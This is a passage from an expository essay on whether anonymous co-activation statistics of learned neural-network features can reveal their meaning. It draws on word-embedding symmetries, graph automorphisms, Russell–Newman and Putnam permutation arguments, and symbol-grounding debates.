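The rotation $U$ in the formula cancels out of inner products, because $(WU)(WU)^\top = WUU^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have an inner product of 0.8. Turning both by 90 degrees gives $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, whose inner product is also 0.8. All four coordinates have changed, but we could not tell from any count which version is right. A coordinate that measured royalty before the rotation might measure a mixture of royalty, gender and geography afterwards.

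When words and contexts have separate vectors, the counts determine even less. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that stretching or shearing all the word vectors doesn't affect the fit if the context vectors undergo a compensating change. This preserves the products between words and contexts but can change the angles between words. Two solutions that fit equally well can therefore give different cosine similarities and different scores on word tasks. Extra constraints can limit these changes to rotations and reflections, which preserve angles.

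Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, prove that the remaining freedom can be removed by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions, at any linearly independent values. This determines all the other vectors. Without this step, averaging over all equally good solutions gives zero for every word, because reversing every vector fits the data just as well. The fixed values are arbitrary and don't come from the counts, so they set the coordinates without showing what any vector means.

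Counts can still single out certain axes. If the eigenvalues of $M^\star$ all differ, the directions of its layers are unique except for sign, and an analyst can rank them by strength. Carrington and colleagues make the solution to their own problem unique by using a similar ordering and requiring the first nonzero entry on each axis to be positive. An analyst with anonymous features could therefore find the second strongest axis and list the features at either end of it, but could not tell from the list that the axis concerned government, or which end was which.

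For features, the phi coefficient gives an exact geometry of this kind. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that a table of correlations is a table of inner products between the original variables, once each has been shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and length 1. Since phi is a correlation, the squared distance between two features is $2(1-\phi)$. Features A and B have a phi of 0.34, so they are about 1.15 apart. Uncorrelated features are 1.41 apart, and features that always fire together are at the same point. The pairwise counts determine all these distances, and therefore the whole arrangement up to rotation or reflection.

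Rotating the arrangement changes the coordinates but preserves the distances and angles, and each point still represents the same feature. The coordinates therefore contain no information beyond those distances and angles. Any attempt to identify feature 3450 from pairwise counts has to rely on them and on how often each feature fires.

### Recovering relations

In a famous example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The four words form a parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "king" matches the step from "woman" to "queen". If feature counts contain similar parallelograms, co-activation might show how features relate to one another.

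Korchinski and colleagues explain parallelograms with a model in which each word is a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, written as $\alpha = +1$ or $-1$. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, both values of every attribute are equally common. If two words agree on attribute $k$, their co-occurrence relative to chance is multiplied by $1 + s_k$, and if they disagree, by $1 - s_k$, where $s_k$ measures how strongly the attribute matters. PMI is the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum:

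$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}, \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

Apart from the constant, this is an inner product between vectors with one coordinate per attribute, $\sqrt{\gamma_k}\,\alpha^{(k)}$. With a strength of 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender, the four words have these coordinates:

| | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
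| "king" | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| "man" | −0.83 | −0.45 |
| "woman" | −0.83 | 0.45 |
| "queen" | 0.83 | 0.45 |

"King" minus "man" plus "woman" is $(0.83, 0.45)$, exactly the position of "queen".

With PMI, the parallelogram is exact however strong the attributes are. Without the logarithm, it requires weak attributes of similar strength and few dimensions, because combinations such as royal-and-feminine add their own layers. Wikipedia data show the same pattern, with embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio doing better on 19,544 standard analogies than those built from the ratio itself.

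The structure also survives noise and large deletions. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and deleted 85% of the words, which removed over 97% of the table, and analogies still worked very well. They also erased the entries for every pair that exemplified a relation, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". With eight attributes, there are 256 words, and the pairs for one relation account for only 256 of the table's 65,536 entries. The relation survived because it is spread across how both words in each pair co-occur with all the others. Accuracy on Wikipedia also fell only slightly after similar deletions.

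This is encouraging for features such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", which never fire on the same token. If the relation between two features depends mainly on their other neighbours, an analyst may be able to recover it even if the two never fire together. Parallelograms might also help tell synonyms from opposites. In the model, synonyms have the same attributes and so occupy the same point, while words that differ in one attribute are separated by a step that recurs in many other pairs. The repeated step is evidence of a systematic relation, and a single cosine can't provide that evidence.

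The evidence has limits even for words. Karkada and colleagues compared the steps for about 30 word pairs at a time and found a shared direction with a lot of noise. Adding dimensions at first strengthened the shared direction relative to the noise, then weakened it. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses hierarchies using WordNet, a database that links specific words to more general ones. The average value of $M^\star$ falls as the distance between two words in the hierarchy grows, so counts also contain some information about hierarchy.

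The result is also harder to apply to a sparse dictionary because a feature is supposed to isolate one attribute, while a word combines many. An ideal dictionary might contain a "royal" feature and a "feminine" feature but none for "queen", and would then lack the four points needed to form a parallelogram. Real dictionaries fall short of this ideal, as Levinson's features for "too hot" and "me too" show, so some parallelograms may exist. Their number depends on how the dictionary divides up concepts, which the theory of word vectors doesn't cover.

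Even a perfect parallelogram doesn't show what relation it represents. In the simplest version of the model, swapping every masculine word with its feminine counterpart leaves every PMI the same, because $\alpha_i\alpha_j$ doesn't change when both signs do. The analyst learns that the same attribute separates "king" from "queen" and "man" from "woman", but not that the attribute is gender or which words are feminine. If one value of the attribute were rarer, its frequency would distinguish the two sides, but the analyst still wouldn't know what either side means.

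### Inside a neural network

Word2vec trains its vectors on pair counts, so their geometry is almost certain to reflect those counts. Prieto and colleagues asked whether a network with a different task would also arrange its features according to co-activation. They took text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed very common words such as prepositions, and used the 10,000 most frequent remaining words as the vocabulary. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Since every input feature was a known word, they could compare the network's arrangement with the truth.

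The network was an autoencoder that, unlike a sparse autoencoder, compressed each list to a smaller number of values, $m$, and then rebuilt it. Each word $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ in the compressed space, and the network rebuilds its entry $f_i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is interference, the contribution of the other words in the passage. If "December" often appears with "Christmas", a positive inner product between their directions makes the presence of one useful evidence for the other. Earlier work on superposition mostly treated interference as noise, which a network should reduce by keeping directions nearly at right angles and then remove with the ReLU and a negative bias.

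For example, the network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members when they were presented alone. In real passages, its reconstructions explained over half of the variation in whether each of these words appeared. Other words in the passage improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false signal for it.

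With only 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by subject, including sports, proper names and verbs. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours shared patterns of co-occurrence because using only the strongest $m$ of them requires a total squared weight of $m$, while keeping 10,000 words nearly separate requires about 10,000. The months of the year also formed a circle that matched their correlations in the text.

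The text was the same at 200 and 800 dimensions, but the network arranged its features differently, so counts alone don't determine the arrangement. When a network has enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction, the geometry disappears from the weights even though the correlations remain in the data. An analyst working from co-activation would recover the structure of the data in either case, but could be wrong about how closely the network's directions follow it.

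Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained it to list the words that had appeared so far in a passage. This is close to the autoencoder's task, so the finding is only modest further evidence that such clusters form in models that predict the next word.

They also found that words the network reconstructed badly, with under 30% of their variation explained, still fell into sensible clusters. The network had placed these words near the ones they usually occur with before it could represent each one accurately. So a feature's position among related features can be correct without containing enough information to identify the word.

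### Circles and maps without correlation

Some features have a clear geometry that doesn't come from co-activation. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which detect whether something is there, from value-coding features, which use a direction to represent a quantity such as an angle or a latitude. They trained small networks on two tasks that needed quantities.

In modular addition, a network receives two integers from 0 to 112 and must output their sum, which wraps back to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock. In the map task, a network receives two of the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States and must output the direction of one from the other, using eight compass directions. For example, Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of inputs appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two integers or cities occurred together more often than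 any other two.

The networks nevertheless learned ordered arrangements. The integers formed circles when projected onto directions for sines and cosines. For the cities, Prieto and colleagues fitted a linear readout of map coordinates on some of the embeddings and applied it to others. It explained 98% of the variation in the held-out cities' coordinates.

To test whether the networks used the value-coding directions, the researchers kept only those directions in one experiment and removed only those in another. The first experiment replaced over 90% of the dimensions with their average values.

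| Accuracy | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The circles and maps were therefore central to the calculation, not just visible in a plot. But an analyst with only the co-activation record of the inputs would miss them. If every pair occurs as often as chance predicts, every off-diagonal entry of $M^\star$ is zero, and the integers or cities are all equally far apart. Converting activations to ones and zeros would also discard their values.

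What the analyst could recover depends on which features the record includes. If it included the answers in the map task, Seattle would occur with "north-west" far more often than Miami would, and pairwise counts might reveal much of the map. Including the answers wouldn't help with modular addition. Over the complete set of sums, each integer in each input position occurs exactly once with every possible answer, so the pairwise counts are still uniform. The rule appears only in combinations of two inputs and an answer, much as the three-feature patterns described earlier differed despite having identical pairwise counts. The full anonymous record would contain those combinations, and it could reveal that the features form a cycle. But it couldn't reveal which feature stands for 1, because doubling every number modulo 113 leaves the whole addition table correct.

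## Can different labels fit the same co-activation pattern?

If each feature stands for a number modulo 113, doubling every number changes which feature stands for 1 but leaves the addition table correct. Similarly, if an analyst can swap the concepts assigned to some features without changing any pairwise co-activation count, the counts cannot show which assignment is right.

Call the table $A$, with $a_{ij}$ as the count for features $i$ and $j$. A relabelling is a permutation $\sigma$ of the features for which

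$$a_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)} = a_{ij}$$

for every $i$ and $j$. The condition includes the diagonal, which holds each feature's own total, so a relabelling can only exchange features that fire equally often. In this small example, features 1 and 2 can change places:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Feature 2 | 5 | 100 | 40 |
| Feature 3 | 40 | 40 | 300 |

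Suppose the analyst knows that features for Arabic and Hebrew script should each fire 100 times, including 40 times alongside a feature for religion. Feature 1 could then represent either script. If the two scripts had different expected counts with religion, and the table showed the same difference, only one assignment of labels would fit.

Mathematicians call such a permutation an automorphism. They usually study automorphisms in networks where each link is either present or absent, but *Exploiting symmetry in network analysis* (Sánchez García, 2018) applies the definition to any table of real numbers. It also shows that any measure that depends only on the table has the same symmetries. Converting the counts to PMI or phi, or using them to compute distances between features, therefore cannot break a tie.

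### Twelve months, 24 labellings

There is more than one way to assign the names of the months that fits their co-occurrence pattern almost equally well. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia occur near one another. The normalised co-occurrence $M^\star$ of two months depends mainly on the interval between them. "January" and "March" are about as strongly associated as "June" and "August", and the association weakens roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

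Suppose the dependence were exact, with a different value of $M^\star$ for each interval from one month to six. Any change of labels that preserves all the intervals then fits the matrix perfectly:

| Change of labels | "January" and "March" become | New interval | Fits the matrix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move every label three months on | "April" and "June" | 2 months | Yes |
| Reverse the year, so that "January" becomes "December", "February" becomes "November" and so on | "December" and "October" | 2 months | Yes |
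| Exchange only "January" and "February" | "February" and "March" | 1 month | No |

An analyst can put the label "January" on any of the 12 features. "February" must then go to one of that feature's two nearest neighbours, and this choice determines the rest. So $12 \times 2 = 24$ labellings fit equally well, 12 of them rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and 12 reflections.

Without the matrix, there are $12! = 479{,}001{,}600$ ways to assign the months to the features. The matrix rules out all but 24. This strongly supports the claim that co-activation can show how features relate to one another, but gives no support to the claim that it can show which month each feature represents, because every feature receives each month in exactly two of the 24 labellings.

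The embedding's geometry has the same ambiguity. Karkada and colleagues prove that a matrix of this kind gives each month coordinates that are sines and cosines of its position in the year. The strongest pair is proportional to $\cos(2\pi m/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi m/12)$ for month $m$, which places the months on a circle. Both coordinates have the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues don't single out an axis, and any point on the circle could be January.

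Other families of concepts have fewer symmetries. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between two years also depends mainly on the interval between them. But the years from 1700 to 2020 form a line with two ends, so the only relabeling that preserves every interval is reversing the whole sequence. The reversed labels would still not fit the real data exactly, because the many Wikipedia articles about the two world wars distort the later part of the line.

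### What breaks the tie

The months are not fully interchangeable in real text either. They may occur at different rates, for example. $M^\star$ corrects for this, but the raw counts include the frequencies on the diagonal. If all twelve months had different frequencies, no rotation or reflection would preserve the diagonal. But to use this, the analyst would have to know which month comes up most often in that kind of text, which is not in the record.

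"May" also expresses possibility or permission, which distorts its position so much that Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the axes of the circle. An analyst who expected this distortion could use it to find May. That would rule out every rotation of the month labels but leave one reflection, which keeps May and November in place and swaps April with June.

This clue could be weaker for features than for words. When Karkada and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 the name of each month alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When they put each name in the sentence "The month of the year is ...", the distortion faded. If a dictionary has separate features for the month and the verb "may", its month features would probably form a more regular circle, which would make them harder to tell apart by position.

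Seasonal words can also rule out rotated month labels if the analyst recognises the words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" show the opposite pattern, so someone who recognised a "ski" feature could tell which side of the circle was winter. In an anonymous record, "ski" is only another number, and the analyst has to consider rotating the seasonal words along with the months. The simplest model that Karkada and colleagues use places seasonal words at even intervals through the year, so the whole collection can rotate without changing the PMI. Anonymous seasonal words can rule out rotations only if they are irregular, for example if winter has more of them than summer.

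Their contribution to the order of the months is much clearer. Karkada and colleagues replaced the count for every pair of months with the number expected by chance, which set all 144 month-month entries of $M^\star$ to zero. They then computed a 1,000-dimensional embedding from the whole matrix. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted associations.

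The researchers repeated this with a much smaller matrix containing only the months and ten seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months. The order of the months reappeared, but not when they instead used the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are no more typical of one season than another. In further tests, the error shrank as they added helper words, and did so faster with highly seasonal words than with random ones.

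Karkada and colleagues explain that the time of year affects many words, so it produces some of the strongest layers in the matrix. Changing 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries hardly disturbs those layers. They note that word analogies also survive the removal of every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". If feature counts behave the same way, an analyst could arrange twelve month features in order around a circle even if no two of them ever fired on the same token, but the circle wouldn't show which feature stands for January.

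### Does each feature have a unique position?

Most of a large dictionary is probably much less regular than the months. In a graph, the simplest kind of table, any two items are either linked or not. Erdős and Rényi proved in *Asymmetric Graphs* (1963) that almost all large finite graphs have no symmetry, so each item has a unique position in the pattern of links.

A calculation for pairs shows why. Two items can change places only if every other item has links to both of them or to neither. If each link is present with probability one half, each of the other $n-2$ items meets this condition with probability one half. The expected number of interchangeable pairs is therefore

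$$\binom{n}{2}\,2^{-(n-2)}$$

With 20 items this is about 0.0007, and with 16,384, the size of a typical dictionary, it is effectively zero. The full proof also covers rearrangements of more than two items, and it shows that creating even one symmetry in a typical large graph requires changing nearly $n/2$ links. For 16,384 features that is about 8,000 links, so a few counting errors would be very unlikely to make two features interchangeable.

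Most pairs of features have no strong association, so a graph of associated features would be sparser than these. Erdős and Rényi report that large graphs remain almost certain to be asymmetric if the average number of links per item is somewhat above the natural logarithm of the number of items. For 16,384 features, that threshold is about 10 links per feature. In sparser graphs, some items have no links, and any two of those are interchangeable.

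*Random Graph Isomorphism* (Babai, Erdős and Selkow, 1980) gives a simple method for finding these unique positions. The method ranks items by number of links, takes the top $3\log_2 n$ as reference points, and gives every other item a code showing which reference points it links to. A dictionary of 16,384 features would have 42 reference points, and each remaining feature's code would be 42 ones and zeros. There are about 4.4 trillion such codes and only 134 million pairs of features, so with random links two features would almost never share a code.

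The method fails if two of the top items have the same number of links, and such ties become unlikely only in very large random graphs. In a feature dictionary, an analyst could instead rank features by how often they fire, since the most frequent features rarely tie. Two analysts given the same record with the features in different orders would then give each feature the same code.

Real networks are more symmetric than random ones. Those that Sánchez García examined typically have a core of nodes with unique positions and many small groups of interchangeable nodes. Merging the interchangeable nodes shrank his test networks by about 2% to 50%. *Approximate Network Symmetry* (2020) describes a common cause of this symmetry, identical branches growing from the same node. The counterpart in a dictionary might be two rare features that each fire only alongside the same broad feature.

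Counts distinguish more features than links do, because two features are interchangeable only if all their counts match. But some differences between counts will be noise. Sánchez García cautions that exact symmetry may be unrealistic when the numbers come from measurement, and *Approximate Network Symmetry* notes that the usual measures give a nearly symmetric network the same score as one with no symmetry. The measured month counts, for example, vary somewhat between pairs the same number of months apart, so probably no relabelling preserves them exactly, yet 24 labellings fit them almost equally well.

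A feature's position is therefore useful only if the co-activation counts that distinguish it from other features recur in a fresh sample of text. Frequent features with thousands of neighbours would probably pass this test, but many rare features would fail it, as would some members of regular families such as the months.

### Does a unique position supply a name?

A 42-digit code can identify feature 3450 without indicating that it responds to Arabic script. Philosophers have debated for almost a century whether a complete description of structure could do more than identify items in this way.

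In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. The mathematician Max Newman gave the example of a map with a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line and knowing someone are otherwise different relations.

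Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that knowing only the structure of something amounts to knowing how many members it has. Any collection of the right size can have any structure, because we can always define a relation that produces it. For example, we could pair 16,384 postal addresses with the 16,384 features of a dictionary in any order, and call two addresses "related" to the extent that their features fire together. The addresses would then have the same structure as the dictionary.

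Newman argued that excluding such invented relations would not help Russell, because there are too many genuine ones. For example, once we have named four objects $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between $a$ and each of the others. Russell would then have to count only important relations, but someone who knows only structure cannot tell which those are. Newman concluded that Russell needed to know at least one relation directly, such as two events being close in space and time.

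Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928. The Russell Archives' catalogue entry, *BRACERS Record Detail for 78793* (2011), summarises it as a concession that he was wrong about structure. In *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, Landini (2018) disputes the usual reading and argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text.

Someone with an anonymous co-activation record is in a better position than the theorist Newman criticized, because they know that the relation between features is firing on the same token. The natural counterpart for concepts is occurring in the same text, and postal addresses do not occur together in the pattern the features require. But the analyst can reject postal addresses as labels only by knowing how often they occur together in that kind of text, and this knowledge comes from outside the record.

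Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), also challenges the relation. Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that in some circumstances "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He chooses the new meanings so that the sentence remains true in exactly the same circumstances as before. The general method is to exchange the things that words refer to and then adjust the meanings of the other words to compensate.

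An analyst could apply Putnam's permutation to features by swapping the labels "Arabic" and "Hebrew". If the two features have different neighbours, the counts no longer match how often the concepts occur together in text, but they do match a substitute relation, "would occur together in text if Arabic and Hebrew changed places". A relabelling as defined above keeps the relation fixed and therefore needs features with matching counts. Because Putnam's permutation changes the relation to fit the labels, it works even in a dictionary where every feature has a unique position, so the theorem of Erdős and Rényi doesn't rule it out.

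W. V. Quine raised a narrower doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears could translate it as "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary stage of a rabbit", since all three are present on the same occasions. Similarly, two concepts that apply to exactly the same tokens have identical co-activation statistics, however large the record. "Arabic letter" and "character with a code in a certain range" could be such a pair. People who read the texts on which a feature fires also face this problem, so it isn't specific to co-activation. But an analyst with an anonymous record also doesn't know the feature's general subject, such as whether it concerns Arabic at all.

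### Natural properties as a constraint

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) credits Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument and accepts its logic. If we can interpret words however we like, almost any consistent theory can be made true, provided the world contains enough things. Lewis finds this conclusion incredible and infers that something besides our theories must constrain what words refer to.

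Many philosophers would look for that constraint in the causal chains that lead from things to the words for them. An analyst can't trace such chains in the anonymous record, because it leaves out the inputs that cause each feature to fire. This gap is related to what Stevan Harnad later called the symbol grounding problem.

Lewis prefers to constrain interpretation by the things themselves. Some classes reflect real similarities in nature while others are arbitrary, and the more natural ones are more eligible to be what a word refers to. An object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, a nearby sparrow, his left shoe and the ink in one of his sentences is a poor candidate. The best interpretation balances making our theory true against choosing eligible referents.

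Putnam usually responds that such proposals are just more theory, whose words also need interpreting. Lewis answers that a correct interpretation must satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a description of the constraint true. This answer is convincing for the analyst's purposes, because the analyst already speaks a language in which "occurs in the same text" has a meaning. If Putnam's doubt undermined that phrase, it would also undermine labels based on reading the inputs.

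Eligibility therefore helps the analyst dismiss Putnam's substitute relation, which is much less natural than ordinary co-occurrence. It also counts against gerrymandered labels, such as "Arabic in the first half of the record and Hebrew in the second". But the analyst can't use it to choose between Arabic and Hebrew, which seem equally natural, or among the 24 labellings of the months, which all use the same twelve concepts. Lewis allows that rabbit parts and rabbit stages are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but argues that it has severe limitations.

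### If position is meaning

The arguments of Newman and Putnam rest on the assumption that a feature has a meaning beyond its position, which a description of the structure might not capture. Under some theories of meaning, this assumption is false. According to semantic holism, an expression's meaning depends on its relations to many or all of the other expressions in its language. In conceptual-role semantics, which Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed in different forms, a mental state's meaning is at least partly its role in thought. If a feature's meaning is its position in the structure, an analyst who has found its unique position has also found its meaning.

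In *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Musil (2020) applies holism to word2vec. Retraining the model from a different random start gives every word a different vector, so a single vector has no significance outside its own model. Musil argues that a vector's only meaning is its position among the others. He acknowledges that holism makes it harder to explain how words refer to things, but adds that reference may simply be hard to explain.

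Co-activation is a poor substitute for the roles these theories describe. A conceptual role includes inferences, such as the step from "today is Monday" to "tomorrow is Tuesday", whereas pairwise counts record only how often two features fired on the same token. Some versions, including Harman's, also count perception and action as parts of the role. Their closest counterparts here are the inputs and the effects on output, which the anonymous record leaves out.

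Symmetry creates a further difficulty. Sánchez García shows that any measure of a single node has the same value for all nodes that a relabelling can exchange. In the exactly cyclic matrix, that includes all twelve months, so if meaning were only position in that matrix, "January" and "July" would mean the same thing. A holist could answer that the full dictionary is not perfectly cyclic, since features such as "ski" give each month a position of its own. But then the months' differences in meaning would depend on irregularities in the dictionary, which retraining could change. For example, when Levinson's penalized dictionary split the feature for "too", every feature that fired with it acquired a new set of neighbours. On a strict holist view, all of those features changed their meaning slightly.

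Even if the holists are right that a feature's meaning is its position among other features, the analyst still lacks an English label for it. To call the feature "Arabic", the analyst would have to compare its position with that of Arabic in a system whose labels are already known.

Lewis's account of how new words acquire reference is more useful here. A detective who already speaks English can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes, or introduce two names together by proposing that Jack did one thing, Jill did another, and the two are related in a certain way. If exactly one pair of people fits the whole description, both names acquire a referent. Lewis argues that this works for a few names at a time because the rest of the language already has meaning. It fails if we introduce every word at once, because no older vocabulary then restricts the interpretation.

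An anonymous record is like the part of the detective's theory about how Jack and Jill are related, extended to thousands of suspects, with nothing about what any of them did. Learning what even one feature represents can rule out many labellings. If the analyst learned that one feature represented January, only two of the 24 labellings of the months would remain, one running forwards through the year and the other backwards. Identifying a second month would settle the direction, unless that month was July, which is in the same place in both.

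## Do the grounding critiques apply to learned features?

Learning that one feature represents January helps the analyst because it ties the anonymous record to something outside it. Cognitive scientists call the tie between a symbol and what it represents "grounding", and several have argued that no system can get it from the relations among its own symbols alone. They were writing about computer programs and, later, language models. Their arguments clearly apply to an analyst who has only a co-activation record, but less clearly to the features themselves, because inputs cause a feature to fire.

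### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more characters the learner can't read. A Chinese speaker could interpret the entries, but the meaning would come from the speaker's head. Harnad wanted to know how meaning could belong to the symbol system itself.

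Harnad thinks that learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone would be difficult as a second language and impossible as a first. He compares the second-language case to deciphering an ancient script, which cryptologists can do because they already know a language and a lot about the world. An analyst with an anonymous co-activation record is in the cryptologist's position, because they speak English and can guess which concepts a dictionary of features probably contains.

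*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* treats a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words in its definition. The 2008 paper shows that nobody can learn every word from definitions alone, because the definitions are circular. A reader who first learns a limited "grounding set" of words in some other way can learn the rest from their definitions.

Co-activation counts are less informative than definitions. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra on first seeing one, after reading that a zebra is a horse with stripes. But if an analyst knows which features represent horses and stripes, and finds a third that often fires with both, the third might represent either zebras or jockeys in striped shirts.

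Harnad's own solution relies on something close to learned features. He proposed attaching elementary names to detectors that respond to whatever distinguishes, for example, horses from other animals. He called the link between a detector and the objects it picks out "a purely causal connection". He suggested that neural networks could learn these detectors, and his critique was not aimed at such networks because he did not count them as symbol systems. But he also thought that a detector's response means nothing until it can combine with others in statements such as the one about zebras.

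He also separated discriminating from identifying. Discriminating is judging how alike two things are, which a person can do without knowing what either of them is. Identifying is recognising what something is, for example that it is a horse. Co-activation statistics support the first kind of judgement, since they show how similar two features' firing patterns are.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between these expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Those intents are about something outside language. They argue that a model trained only on text, however much of it, cannot learn meaning because it has access only to form.

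Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which knows no English and has never seen life on land, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. Bender and Koller expect it to manage small talk but to fail when the islander asks how to build a coconut catapult, because it has never connected the word "coconut" with any object.

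That prediction about behaviour has not held up. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) already noted that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and in its version of the story, the islanders might never notice the switch. The argument about reference is harder to dismiss. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) illustrates the problem with an octopus that suddenly has to determine which object is a coconut. Its skill with the word would not help, and neither would knowing which words occur near "coconut", because it doesn't know what those words refer to.

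### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller made a similar argument about programming: a learner who sees only source code cannot find out what the code does. Critics replied that code often contains tests. If a programmer writes `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3`, the second line is evidence that `x` and `3` have the same value, because programmers usually write assertions that are true. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could get from this kind of evidence.

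They give the learner an oracle. For any two expressions $e$ and $e'$ in any surrounding text $\kappa$, the oracle returns 1 if the expressions have the same value there and 0 if they don't. Using it, the learner must compute a representation $\mu(e)$ for each expression. A second program, $\delta$, then has to tell from two representations, without the oracle, whether the expressions are equal. Writing $v(e \mid \kappa)$ for the value of $e$ in context $\kappa$, the learner succeeds if

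$$v(e \mid \kappa) = v(e' \mid \kappa) \iff \delta\big(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa\big) = 1$$

for every context in which both expressions are valid.

Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can represent which expressions have the same value if an expression's value never depends on where it occurs, a condition they call strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. In simple arithmetic, "2+2" and "4" get the same number, and "5" gets a different one. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

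The learner now represents "2+2" and "4" as having the same value, but nothing in the procedure connects that value with four of anything. The theorem requires only that the representations preserve sameness of value, which numbered classes can do. An analyst who sorted features into perfect groups would likewise have numbered groups, and the sorting alone would not show what each group represents.

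Their negative result concerns expressions whose value depends on context. Each program in their example states a number $n$ and defines an expression, `leq()`, that is true if $n$ is smaller than a secret number $m$. If $m$ is infinite, `leq()` always equals `True`. The learner can check only finitely many programs before settling on a representation. Suppose it checks values of $n$ up to 1,000 and finds that `leq()` equals `True` every time. Then $m$ could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. A program with $n = 5{,}000$ would give opposite answers in the two cases, so the learner's representation must be wrong in one of them. Checking more programs doesn't solve the problem, because $m$ could always be one more than the largest $n$ checked.

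This proof depends on requiring a correct answer in every one of infinitely many contexts. If $n$ had a known maximum of one million, the learner could find where the answers change in about 20 queries by repeatedly halving the range. The model also leaves out the state of the world beyond the text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they think a similar result probably holds there.

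Neither theorem transfers directly to features, because a co-activation record contains no assertions. When two features fire on the same token, both are active, but that doesn't mean they have the same value. The negative result has only a modest counterpart for features, which is that a finite record can't guarantee that two features that have fired identically so far will do so on the next token.

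### Can meaning do without reference?

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" is difficult to explain by reference. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know what the term means without having considered all these possible referents. Piantadosi and Hill propose that its meaning comes mainly from the role of a stamp, which someone buys and attaches to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

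This is a version of the conceptual-role semantics of Harman and Block. Piantadosi and Hill follow Block in illustrating it with the equation $f = ma$, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. People can think meaningfully about all three without knowing what mass ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill keep reference as one optional part of a concept's role. On their view, the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

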